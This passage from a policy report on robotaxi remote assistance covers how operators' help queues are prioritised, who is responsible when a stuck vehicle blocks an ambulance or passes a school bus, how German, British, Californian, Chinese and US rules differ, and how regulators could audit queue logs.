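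The alternative is to let operators decide case by case. They can notice things the rule's writers didn't foresee, such as a passenger who has stopped answering or smoke behind a car. But an operator who concentrates on one vehicle sees little of the others in the queue and often has only seconds to decide. Different operators would also give similar passengers different places in the queue, depending on the operators' habits, sympathies and tiredness. And it is unfair to make an operator decide alone, during a blackout, how much 500 people's time is worth.

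The rule should therefore set the normal order, and operators should have limited freedom to depart from it. If they see a danger the software has missed, they should be able to move that request into the emergency class at once. Moving a request down is riskier, because an operator whose video shows no problem may not know that an ambulance is waiting just outside the camera's view. A fleet manager who can see the whole queue should confirm that change first.

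## Who answers for the choice

Suppose a robotaxi company has a sensible priority rule and its operators follow it, but a patient dies in an ambulance stuck behind a car that was still waiting for an answer. The family asks who is responsible. Someone is causally responsible if the ambulance would have got through had they acted differently. They are also morally responsible, and can fairly be blamed, only if they could have acted differently and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Legal responsibility is whatever a court can enforce, such as damages, a fine or the loss of a permit, and it doesn't always require blame. An operator who approves a crossing because the video has frozen may cause a crash without deserving blame, but the employer may still have to pay damages.

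### Who makes the choice

At Waymo and Tesla, software connects operators to cars in the queue, so operators don't choose which car to help first. Whoever wrote or approved the software's rule decided the order. The length of the queue depends on the planner who set the number of operators on shift and on the manager who can suspend the service.

The hypothetical blackout described earlier, with 829 cars and 70 operators, gives a rough idea of how much each of them controls. A car in that blackout waits an average of 2.9 minutes from request to answer, including half a minute with the operator. Suppose one of those cars is blocking an ambulance.

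| Who acts differently | What they do | Delay for this car | Effect on other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Answers in 15 seconds, not 30 | 2.7 min | Almost none |
| Author of the priority rule | Puts this request first | 0.5 min | Each waits a fraction of a second longer |
| Planner | Puts 119 operators on shift | About 0.6 min | All wait about 0.6 min |
| Manager | Withdraws 339 cars beforehand | About 0.6 min | All wait about 0.6 min |

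The operator controls the least. The other three could each have removed most of the delay alone, so dividing the responsibility into shares that add up to 100% makes no sense. The planner can rightly say that the manager should have suspended the service, and the manager can rightly reply that the planner should have provided more staff, but neither is excused. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

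Responsibility also depends on what each person knew. An operator looking at one intersection can't see who else is waiting. The manager can see the request rate, or should be able to. In San Francisco, the city's dispatchers had been calling Waymo's hotline for almost three hours before the company suspended its service. The planner knows there will be another blackout, but not when.

A company that has prepared reasonably can still face more emergencies after an earthquake than it can handle. Someone will then wait too long for help, but nobody is to blame if everyone acted well. The company may still owe the victims compensation and an explanation.

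Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where machines learn from experience and then act in ways that neither their makers nor their users could predict or control, so that blaming either seems unfair. Software that sorts requests by written classes doesn't create such a gap, because a person approved the classes. Software that has learned the order from operators' past choices comes closer to creating one, since nobody may be able to explain why one car went ahead of another. But somebody decided to use that software knowing this, and can answer for the decision.

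### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next:

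1. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
4. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

There was no crash. The report doesn't mention a queue, so the case is about who is responsible for an answer, not for the order in which requests are answered. But it involves the same people, and in this case there is evidence about what some of them did.

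The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the operator had answered correctly. The NTSB hasn't explained the mistake. The operator had to judge both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and an error about either would lead to the same "No". Markey's office wondered whether the operator held an American driving licence, because Waymo requires its operators in the Philippines to hold only a local one. This operator was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would have made no difference.

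The engineers decided that one "no" from an operator was enough to send the car past the bus, even though a wrong "no" could have killed a child and a wrong "yes" would have delayed the car by only a few seconds. They could have required two operators to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars ask about 2,000 buses with active signals a week and operators wrongly answer "no" once in 200 times, or ten times a week. If two operators answered independently and both had to say "no", the car would get a wrong "no" only once every 20 weeks. The real gain would be smaller, because a blurred picture would mislead both operators. The second opinion also takes up an operator whom another car may need.

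Waymo already knew its cars had a problem with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo described a defect in its automated driving system. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025. The car on Oltorf Street ran the same generation of software, so it had presumably received the update two months earlier.

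Waymo's managers had another way to prevent the incident. In November, Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving while school buses were running, and a district spokesperson said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A pause would have kept this car off Oltorf Street, and it had no passenger to inconvenience. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that its cars pass thousands of school buses safely every week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that the cars do better around school buses than human drivers. The other five vehicles that passed the bus that morning lend him some support, but they don't show how often either kind of driver makes the mistake. A company that has found a defect in its own cars also has a reason to pause them that doesn't apply to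 other people's cars.

Later findings suggest the problem goes well beyond one operator. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reported that the NTSB had added another school bus passing, on 25 March, to its investigation. On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB's investigation began in January and could take 12 to 14 months, so its finding on the probable cause may not come before 2027.

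### The system drives, so who is accountable?

The companies say that the automated driving system does the driving and that the people in the control room only give it information. Peña told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. The companies also assured Markey that the vehicle can reject bad advice.

This arrangement makes sense because the car has sensors on every side and no network delay, so it can brake for a cyclist the operator never saw. It is also safer to have one party in charge than two that each rely on the other to watch the road.

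Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, replies that the industry's position is inconsistent. An operator may decide whether a shape in the road is a person, or whether to let a car move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. He argues that what matters is whether the operator's decision can hurt someone, not whether the operator has a steering wheel. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after an operator gave it a wrong command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

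Koopman also discusses an accident in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The car began to pull over without waiting for its remote staff. Koopman imagines that it had waited, and that an operator had told it to pull over and then ignored signs that someone was underneath. Few people would call that operator blameless, yet on the industry's account the operator only gave advice and the computer was responsible. A computer can't pay damages or feel remorse, so Koopman concludes that nobody would be responsible for a death in some states, such as Oklahoma, where the law treats the automated driving system as responsible for breaking traffic rules.

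That conclusion is too strong for civil claims. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Susanna Gallun, a lawyer who researches transport policy at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida that much depends on whom a state names as the vehicle's operator. Texas names the automated driving system, so a crash victim can't sue a negligent driver but can argue that the vehicle was a defective product or that the company was at fault in deploying it. Alabama law treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator for traffic and criminal law. That person can be negligent like any driver, and their employer can be liable for that negligence. Liability for remote assistance remains unclear under both approaches, because the person assisting contributes to the decision without driving.

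A victim may be able to prove negligence by showing that a careful driver would have waited for the bus, but proving a defect may require expert analysis of the software, which Koopman considers too expensive to help most victims. If a claim is worth $20,000 and the analysis costs $200,000, the right to sue is of little use. The gap he describes is therefore real for small claims, traffic offences and criminal charges, even where someone is liable in theory.

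Finding out which kind of law applies can also be hard. Yoshida describes a Tesla taxi that drove into a construction site in Austin and took about four minutes to get out after the passenger called for help. From the back seat, the passenger couldn't tell whether a person was steering or the software was following suggestions.

Whenever the driving system is engaged, Koopman would hold its manufacturer accountable for negligent driving by the standard that applies to a human driver. If an operator gives bad advice, he would fault the computer for accepting it. This follows naturally from what the companies told Markey, because if a car can reject dangerous advice, a company can't excuse a dangerous manoeuvre by blaming the person who suggested it. The companies agree with Koopman that the system is in charge, but they disagree with him about whether that means the company answers for it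 as a driver would.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although the operator may have had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it.

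Prosecutors have already charged a safety driver inside an autonomous vehicle after a fatal crash. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and weak safety culture.

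Koopman fears the same for remote operators. He imagines a badly paid teenager with one day's training, deciding remotely whether a traffic light is green while a timer counts down to a reprimand. Holding that person responsible for a death would cost the company little and leave the timer in place. He therefore strongly advises against placing the main responsibility on operators, though he wants the law to be able to hold negligent or reckless ones accountable. His proposals include driving licences for all remote staff, training records, periodic skill tests, and logs that identify the person involved in each interaction.

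Logs like these help investigators, but they could also make it easier to scapegoat an operator. After a blackout, the log would name the operator who spent two minutes on an empty car while an ambulance waited, but not the person who decided months earlier that 70 operators were enough. To judge the operator fairly, an investigator would also need to know the length of the queue, how the software had ranked the two cars, and what the operator could see.

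An operator who took the next request the software offered, as instructed, does not deserve blame for the order of the queue, but one who was drunk or who approved crossings without looking at the screen does, however the service is staffed.

### What the law fixes

Lawmakers can control waiting by setting a ratio of operators to vehicles, a time limit for responding, or rules for what must happen when remote help fails. They could also set an order of priority, but none of the laws and proposals below does this.

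| Law or proposal | Ratio | Response time | When remote help fails | Order of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | None | "Without undue delay" for some duties | Vehicle stops itself in as safe a place as possible | None |
| United Kingdom, 2024 Act | None | None | Left to detailed rules | None |
| California, since July 2026 | None | 30 seconds on the emergency line; two minutes to redirect the fleet | Emergency officials can move the vehicle | None |
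| California, from July 2028 | Apparently dropped | As above, plus immediate dispatch of a technician | Technician moves or tows the vehicle | None |
| China, 2023 guideline and 2026 draft standard | At least one operator to three driverless taxis (guideline) | None reported | Vehicle must cope alone (draft) | None reported |
| US federal law | None | None | No rule for remote operation | None |

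### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided a person is responsible for "technical supervision". According to *Technical report of the working group "Research Needs in Teleoperation"* (Baumann, Bengler and colleagues, 2023), this person is the one who provides remote assistance under the Road Traffic Act. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the Act sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise.

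In Germany, a vehicle that can't continue without breaking a traffic rule must stop in a minimal risk condition, suggest a way to go on and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may clear the manoeuvre only if it doesn't endanger traffic, and the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. German law thus requires a safeguard that American companies offer as an assurance. This requirement would not necessarily have prevented the Austin incident, because the car had little basis for doubting the answer it received.

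Once a vehicle has stopped in this state, the supervisor must contact the passengers without undue delay and take the steps needed to keep traffic safe. If ten vehicles stop at once, one supervisor can't do this promptly for all of them. The Act doesn't set an order, but under a general doctrine of German criminal law, a person who has two duties to act and can fulfil only one acts lawfully by fulfilling the weightier duty, or either if they are equal. This protects a supervisor who helps a passenger in danger before attending to an empty car. It doesn't excuse the vehicle's keeper, usually the company, which must make sure that someone supervises the vehicle and is liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, even if the keeper is not at fault.

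The Act also requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal features. This puts one of the German ethics commission's recommendations into law. The rule applies to how the vehicle reacts to an unavoidable accident, so it doesn't govern a queue in a control room, but a company that ranked passengers by age would have trouble explaining why the same principle shouldn't apply there.

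Remote driving falls under a separate ordinance. When Baumann and colleagues wrote their report, remote driving was possible only in individually authorised tests. Since 1 December 2025, the ordinance has allowed it in approved areas for a five-year trial period. The person at the remote controls counts as the driver and has a driver's duties.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility to companies in advance. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator (an organisation, not the person at the screen) must oversee the journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold or falsify important safety information, and prosecutors can charge senior managers who were involved, which makes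 it harder to shift blame onto control-room staff.

The Act leaves most licence conditions to regulations, and the government targeted the second half of 2027 for having the whole system in force. The regulations could specify a staffing level or a response time. They could also require a company to explain how it ranks requests, which would fit an operator's general responsibility for responding to problems.

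### California

California has gone furthest in regulating how quickly a company must respond. A 2024 law, AB 1777, made companies answerable to police and firefighters from July 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a remote operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. Because a driverless vehicle has no driver to ticket, police can also send the manufacturer a notice when the vehicle breaks a traffic rule.

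Current rules require a remote operator to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds and each vehicle to have a two-way voice device. If officials mark an area as off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold during the San Francisco blackout could now report a clear breach. But a company can answer within 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car, and a car stuck at a dark intersection can't leave the area until someone helps it.

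SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, began as a much stricter bill. In March it required at least one remote operator for every three passenger vehicles, an immediate response to all calls, and a technician at the scene within ten minutes. An amendment loosened this to one operator for every five vehicles and a technician within 20 minutes in 90% of cases, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. Neither Legal 500's account of the signed law nor SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions a ratio.

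Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often vehicles request help and treats advising and driving as the same job. The worked example supports the first objection. A fleet of 829 cars would need 166 operators at one for every five cars, or 277 at one for every three. On an ordinary day, only about 14 of them would be busy. In the blackout, with 30 seconds per answer, 119 operators would be enough, so both ratios would prevent the queue. If each answer took two minutes because the intersections were jammed, the company would need 332 operators, more than either ratio requires. A ratio is easy to check and guarantees some reserve, but it doesn't limit how long a vehicle waits for help.

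Instead, the signed law requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The effect of this requirement depends on what "maximum" means. If it is the number of sessions the company's staff can handle, a company with 70 operators needs 70 connections and nothing changes. If it is the number that vehicles might need in a blackout, the company must plan for hundreds. Even then, the duty as Legal 500 describes it covers connections, not the operators who are also needed to free the vehicles.

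The location and licence rules also became narrower. The March version covered everyone who advises or drives a vehicle, while the final law requires only remote drivers to be in the United States. The bill defines remote assistance separately. Waymo says its staff in the Philippines never drive, so they can probably keep answering questions.

Fines come closest to a ranking of who should be helped first. The March version of the bill set fines of $1,000 for a drivable car that obstructs the road for more than five minutes, $5,000 for an obstruction of more than 30 minutes, and $10,000 for one that interferes with an emergency. A company trying to minimize its fines could have used these amounts as weights in its priority rule, and would have had good reason to help a car that was blocking an ambulance before the others.

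The signed law gives companies a weaker incentive to free emergency vehicles first. It sets a fine of up to $10,000 when a vehicle blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes. According to SFCTA, that time is counted only from when officials ask for a technician. Thirty minutes is far too long for a patient in cardiac arrest. A company that frees an ambulance after 25 minutes instead of five still avoids the fine, and it may avoid another by first helping a car that is about to reach the limit. Other duties and the risk of a lawsuit give it reason to free the ambulance sooner.

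### China and federal proposals in the United States

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued a guideline for fully driverless taxis that included a ratio of one remote operator to three vehicles, which has since been relaxed. California's bill started with the same ratio.

On 16 June 2026, after the Wuhan incident, drafters completed a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems and submitted it for approval. Under the standard, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle must handle the situation reasonably with its own systems and may not leave the problem to the remote operator, 凤凰网科技 reports. Whether this would have helped in Wuhan depends on what counts as reasonable. The Apollo Go cars that stopped in fast lanes there were reportedly following their minimal-risk strategy, so the standard will achieve little unless it prohibits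 stopping in a fast lane when the car could reach the shoulder.

The United States has no federal standard for remote operation. On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill on where operators work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting, all areas where his investigation found differences between companies. The list doesn't include staffing levels or rules for overload. Even with rules on the listed topics, an operator in Michigan with a licence and a fast connection could still have answered "No" in Austin.

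Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced in August, addresses the problem more directly. It would require a 24-hour hotline and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles support emergency crews. According to Legal 500, Congress is unlikely to act on it this term. NHTSA has told developers that it sees a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and it is working on the first federal performance standards for automated driving. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that such standards should define what a remote operator may authorise and how quickly someone can withdraw that authority. For example, they could bar a car from passing a school bus on one person's answer alone.

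Congress could also remove existing rules. The SELF DRIVE Act was introduced in the House in February 2026, and the version that the California committee examined in April would override state and local laws on automated vehicles. The committee called the bill's passage speculative. If Congress passed that version without a federal rule on remote operation, California's 30-second limit could disappear with nothing to replace it.

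### When every duty is urgent

Ordinary traffic law sets one priority, which is that drivers have to make way for an ambulance or fire engine with its siren on. A company whose car is blocking an emergency vehicle therefore has a legal reason to free that car before one that is only running late. The rule doesn't help the company decide how soon to help a passenger stopped in a fast lane or a car blocking a full tram, or which of two blocked ambulances to clear a path for first.

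Most of the newer rules require a fast response to each incident separately. From July 2028, a Californian company must send a technician immediately after a crash, when a car obstructs traffic or creates a hazard, and whenever an emergency official asks. If a blackout causes ten such incidents in five minutes and the company has four technicians nearby, it can't send one to all ten immediately. Its duty is the same for a car blocking a fire station's exit as for one in a side street.

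Lawmakers have some reason not to set the order of priority themselves. They can't foresee every combination of emergencies, and a detailed ranking in a statute would be slow to correct if it proved wrong. But they could require each company to have a written rule, name the manager who approved it, and give the highest priority to blocked emergency vehicles and people in immediate danger. Companies could order the remaining requests themselves, and after an accident the manager who approved the rule could be identified as well as the operator.

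## Checking the choices afterwards

A manager who approves a priority rule can answer for it only if someone later checks how it worked. In an audit of prioritisation, auditors review the order in which operators answered requests over some period. They check whether the rule was sound, whether the software and operators followed it, and whether the results were acceptable. A company can fail on any one of these alone. It may perfectly follow a rule that leaves a fire engine waiting behind 40 empty cars, or it may have a good rule but so few operators that people still wait an hour.

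A crash investigation examines one event. To explain why a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, the NTSB has to look at the car, the remote operator and the answer the operator gave. An audit covers the whole queue of help requests, including hours when nobody was hurt, because most bad rankings never cause a crash. If an ambulance waits 40 minutes behind a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi's own data can show the delay, but auditors need data from all the other cars to find out whether an operator could have helped the robotaxi sooner.

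### What to record

Suppose an operator becomes free at 5:43 pm and the software connects them to one car out of several hundred. To judge that choice, an auditor needs:

- every request that was waiting at that moment
- what the company knew about each one, such as the car's position, its passengers and any phone calls about it
- the rank the software gave each request, and the version of the rule it used
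- what the operator did, and why, if they departed from the order
- the times when the car stopped, asked for help, reached an operator, got an answer and moved
- the outcome, for example that the car drove on, asked again or needed a tow

The company must save a record of what it knew when it chose which request to answer first, and not update that record later. If someone relabels a request from "confirm dark signal" to "blocking a fire crew" after the event, the operator who left it waiting will look careless. An auditor can make the opposite mistake if the fire dispatcher's phone call is stored in a separate system, because the request will look as routine to the auditor as it did to the operator.

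The amount of data is manageable because the software only has to log each change to the queue, such as a new request or a new rank, and can rebuild the queue for any moment from those entries. In the worked example with 829 cars and 70 operators, the operators give 8,400 answers an hour. At five changes per request, the log grows by 42,000 lines an hour. Copying the whole queue at every answer would produce about 2.8 million lines an hour, since about 339 cars are waiting at any moment.

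### Requests that nobody answered

A log of answered requests leaves out the people the rule may have treated worst. Suppose 100 cars ask for help. Operators answer 90 after one minute each, and the other ten sit in the road for 30 minutes until police officers or company staff drive them away. The average wait is one minute for the answered requests but 3.9 minutes for all 100, and the longest wait is 30 minutes.

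Most unanswered requests are harmless, since Waymo's cars usually solve the problem before an operator replies. The log therefore has to record how each request ended, so that reviewers can tell a car that drove on after eight seconds from one that police had to move.

Auditors should also count requests that are still open when the reporting period ends. If they count only waits that ended by 6 pm, they will miss a car that has been waiting since 5:20. They should record its wait as "at least 40 minutes".

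Cars without a connection may never send a request, as may have happened in Wuhan. The company can recover their data from the cars later, and an auditor can compare the company's log with reports from the street. Of the 42 incidents that the SFMTA identified in the San Francisco blackout, 32 came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. If a resident reported a car stuck at an intersection and the log shows no stopped car there, the log is incomplete.

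### Waiting times by urgency class

With a complete log, the auditor can calculate each urgency class's median wait, longest wait, and share of waits above some limit. Averages over all classes are of little use, because thousands of quick answers about traffic cones can hide a few very long waits in emergencies.

Reviewers also need to check how the software classified requests. If it treated a request from a car blocking a fire crew as a routine question about a dark traffic signal, the car's ten-minute wait would not stand out among other routine waits. Reviewers should therefore reclassify a random sample of requests, using only what the company knew at the time.

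Random samples are poor at finding rare mistakes. If reviewers check 500 of the 8,400 requests from one hour and find two misplaced emergencies, the best estimate for the whole hour is 34, but the true number could plausibly be from about four to 120. The auditor should also check every request linked to an emergency by outside records, such as a fire department's dispatch log.

### Districts and customer groups

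Two districts can have the same average wait but very different long waits. In this invented example, each district sends 100 requests of the same class.

| | Centre | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50 of 2 min, 50 of 4 min | 90 of 1 min, 10 of 21 min |
| Mean | 3 min | 3 min |
| Median | 3 min | 1 min |
| Longest | 4 min | 21 min |

The median even makes the suburb look better off. A rule that puts cars from low-fare areas last could produce this pattern. The rule makes no difference on a quiet day, but whenever a queue forms, those cars wait until the others have been helped.

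A gap like this is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the rule is unfair. The suburb may have worse mobile coverage or more confusing intersections, or the gap may be due to chance. If each long wait were equally likely to occur in either district, independently of the others, the probability that all ten would occur in the suburb would be one in 1,024. But the waits of ten cars stuck in the same local power cut are related, so the auditor should check whether the pattern recurs in other incidents.

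The same comparison works for premium and ordinary customers, and for passengers and people outside the vehicle. The comparison is harder for passengers with disabilities, because the company may not know who they are and may have no good reason to ask everyone. Volunteers who use wheelchairs or are deaf could take test rides and request help.

### Replaying the queue

An auditor can also replay the recorded requests in a simulation that handles them in a different order. Suppose one operator receives a routine request from car P at minute 0, another from car Q at minute 1, and a request from car R, which is blocking an ambulance, at minute 2. The requests from P and Q take three minutes each to handle, and the one from R takes two.

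Under arrival order, the operator finishes P at minute 3, Q at minute 6 and R at minute 8. If urgent requests go first, the operator still finishes P at minute 3, then R at minute 5 and Q at minute 8. The ambulance gets through three minutes sooner, and Q waits two minutes longer.

If Q is stopped directly in front of R, R can't move until Q has gone, so the three minutes saved in the simulation wouldn't be saved on the road. A replay that treats cars as independent will make a new rule look better than it is, particularly in a traffic jam.

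An auditor should first replay the incident under the rule the company used. If the simulated waits differ greatly from the recorded ones, the simulation isn't good enough to test another rule. Even a simulation that passes this test relies on guesses about how long unanswered requests would have taken to handle, and whether a car freed at one dark intersection would have stopped at the next and asked again. The auditor can run the replay with short and long handling times, and trust only the conclusions that hold for both. An auditor who tries 50 rules on one blackout is likely to find one that works well by luck, and so should test the best one on a different incident.

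A replay can show that helping the vehicles in a different order would probably have freed a blocked ambulance sooner, but it can't prove that the patient would have lived. It also can't show how much weight each factor should get, because the auditor has to enter the weights before running it.

### Surge drills

Logs cover only emergencies that have already happened. In a surge drill, a company sends its control room many simulated requests at once and measures what operators do. The company could replay the requests from 5 to 6 pm on the day of the San Francisco blackout, hide ten emergencies among them, and count how many of the ten reach an operator within a minute. One of the ten should arrive as a phone call from a fire dispatcher, to test whether anyone matches the call to the right car.

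The joint exercises SFMTA wants include tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a scenario, and road exercises if a city requests them. Planners often base tabletop exercises on reviews of real events, which is one reason the city wants the details of the December stops. It wants participation to be compulsory for companies because, in its experience, they cooperate best while waiting for a permit.

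Waymo has staff who could run such drills. In its January filing, Waymo (2026) described a round-the-clock team of incident managers and more than 100 on-call specialists, whose work includes planning for crises. Even with good staff, drills have limits. People who know they are in a drill may be unusually alert, and a company that has rehearsed a blackout many times can still be unprepared for an earthquake.

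### Knowing how it ended

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which is called hindsight bias. Suppose 400 cars send the same question about a traffic light that has gone out, and one of them is blocking an ambulance. A reviewer who knows which one will notice a faint siren or a flash of red at the edge of the picture, and may think the operator should have noticed too.

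To reduce hindsight bias, an auditor can show reviewers the request from the car that blocked the ambulance, mixed with requests that ended harmlessly, without revealing the outcomes. If most reviewers also fail to pick it out, it is unfair to blame the operator. The person who wrote the rule has a weaker excuse, because it was easy to predict that one of the 400 cars might block an ambulance, even if nobody could have known which one.

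Bad choices that cause no harm need the same attention as those that do. If a car blocks a fire station's exit for 20 minutes and no alarm sounds, ranking that car too low was as bad a choice as if there had been a fire.

### What California collects

In Decision 24-11-002, from November 2024, the California Public Utilities Commission defined a stoppage event as one in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside assistance. Ordinary stops at red lights or for passengers don't count. The event is timed from when the vehicle stops, even if it stopped for a routine reason, until it moves again, whether or not under its own power.

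Companies must file quarterly reports that list each event of two minutes or more, with its exact place and times, whether a passenger was on board, and whether the vehicle was blocking a traffic lane, public transport, a fire station or an emergency crew. The reports also include monthly totals for events of 30 seconds or more, with the mean and median time to resolution and the percentage of vehicles that someone had to remove.

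To check the priority rule, Commission staff could use the individual reports to list every car that was stopped at 5:43 pm and see whether those in front of emergency vehicles moved sooner than those in side streets. The monthly figures would not reveal a bad rule. In the example of the two districts, the mean is the same and the median favours the suburb.

The length of a stop would not show why the car was waiting. One car might wait nine and a half minutes for an operator who then solves the problem in 30 seconds, while another reaches an operator immediately but needs ten minutes of help. Both would appear as ten-minute stops. The CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal* (2023), an earlier plan by the commission's enforcement division, would have required reports to include the time at which a remote operator connected to the vehicle. The final decision requires response times only for staff who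 travel to the vehicle.

The order may leave another gap, because it limits individual reports to stops "in passenger service". The commission wrote that empty cars count, since they may be on their way to a customer, but it is unclear whether that covers a car driving back to the depot after the company has suspended its service. Reports of stuck cars in San Francisco peaked after the suspension.

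### The dispute over the definition

The commission chose a compromise between broader and narrower reporting requirements. Its staff had proposed reports on every minimal risk condition, and San Francisco thought that even reports on every assistance request could be helpful. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only vehicles that someone had to retrieve in person, since reaching a minimal risk condition is a required safety function and often doesn't indicate a problem.

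Waymo suggested the term "stoppage event" in place of "immobilization", but still disagreed with the definition. It wanted to count only stops with passengers on board. Waymo and an industry association also warned that data on routine driving could mislead the public. The commission called that concern premature because it had not yet decided what to publish.

Waymo's best objection, which it repeated after the blackout, is that only an expert review can show whether a car needed the help it got. That is a fair criticism of the count, but experts wouldn't have to review all 1,593 stops from the blackout. If they checked a random 200 and found that 60% had needed help, the true share would probably lie between 53% and 67%. Whether a car could have gone on alone also matters little for an audit of priority, because the car was stopped in the road waiting for an answer and somebody had decided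 which car would get one first.

### Trade secrets

Waymo initially refused to give any figures for the blackout. At a commission conference on 9 January 2026, its representative Jack Stoddard declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

Three days later, Mason (2026) set out in *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-Mail Ruling* how a company could keep its answers confidential. The company had to file a motion with a declaration detailed enough to support each claim, publish a version with the confidential parts blacked out, and send the full version under seal to the commissioner in charge, his advisers and the judge.

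On 30 January Waymo published the numbers of cars and stops after all. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it still claimed confidentiality for the same kind of data in its quarterly reports. SFCTA reported that at the San Francisco hearing on 2 March, Waymo still withheld the length of the stops, its staffing ratio and its plans to add capacity. The published totals don't include waiting times, so readers can't use them to detect a bad priority rule.

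The companies mainly argue that rivals would learn from the data. Tesla told Senator Markey that revealing how often its operators take control "would necessarily reveal highly sensitive trade secrets", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reported that Waymo doesn't want American or foreign competitors to know how mature its technology is. This is plausible for the number of requests per mile, from which a competitor could learn a good deal about the software.

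Missy Cummings, the former safety adviser, has a different explanation for the secrecy. She thinks the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Both explanations may be true, since a company would want to hide a product's weaknesses from both competitors and customers.

The argument is much weaker for where and how long a vehicle stops on a public street, since anyone there can see it. SFMTA wants the commission to reject confidentiality for these facts and to decide in advance which kinds of data are public. It fears a repeat of the dispute with ride-hailing companies such as Uber, which has lasted more than a decade. In the 2024 decision, the commission left the question open until companies had made complete claims. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a page that tracks the quarterly filings, warns that companies may black out entire tables of numbers while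 the commission reviews their claims.

In 2022 Waymo won a court ruling that let it keep parts of its records at a state regulator secret. Waymo had argued that those parts covered, among other things, how its cars interact with support staff. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) noted that the unnamed party who had asked for the records never joined the case, which appeared to be a key factor in the ruling. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how a court would decide a contested claim.

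Filing the full queue log under seal would protect a company's secrets and still let a regulator find a bad rule, provided the regulator has staff who can analyse the log. But a city planning for the next blackout would learn nothing from the sealed log. To fill part of that gap, the company could publish, for each urgency class, the longest wait and the share of requests that waited more than five minutes. These figures show how well it serves its queue without revealing how often its cars ask for help.

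### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent letters to seven companies, each containing 14 questions. The questions covered how often vehicles get human help, the location and qualifications of operators, network delay and cybersecurity. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office.

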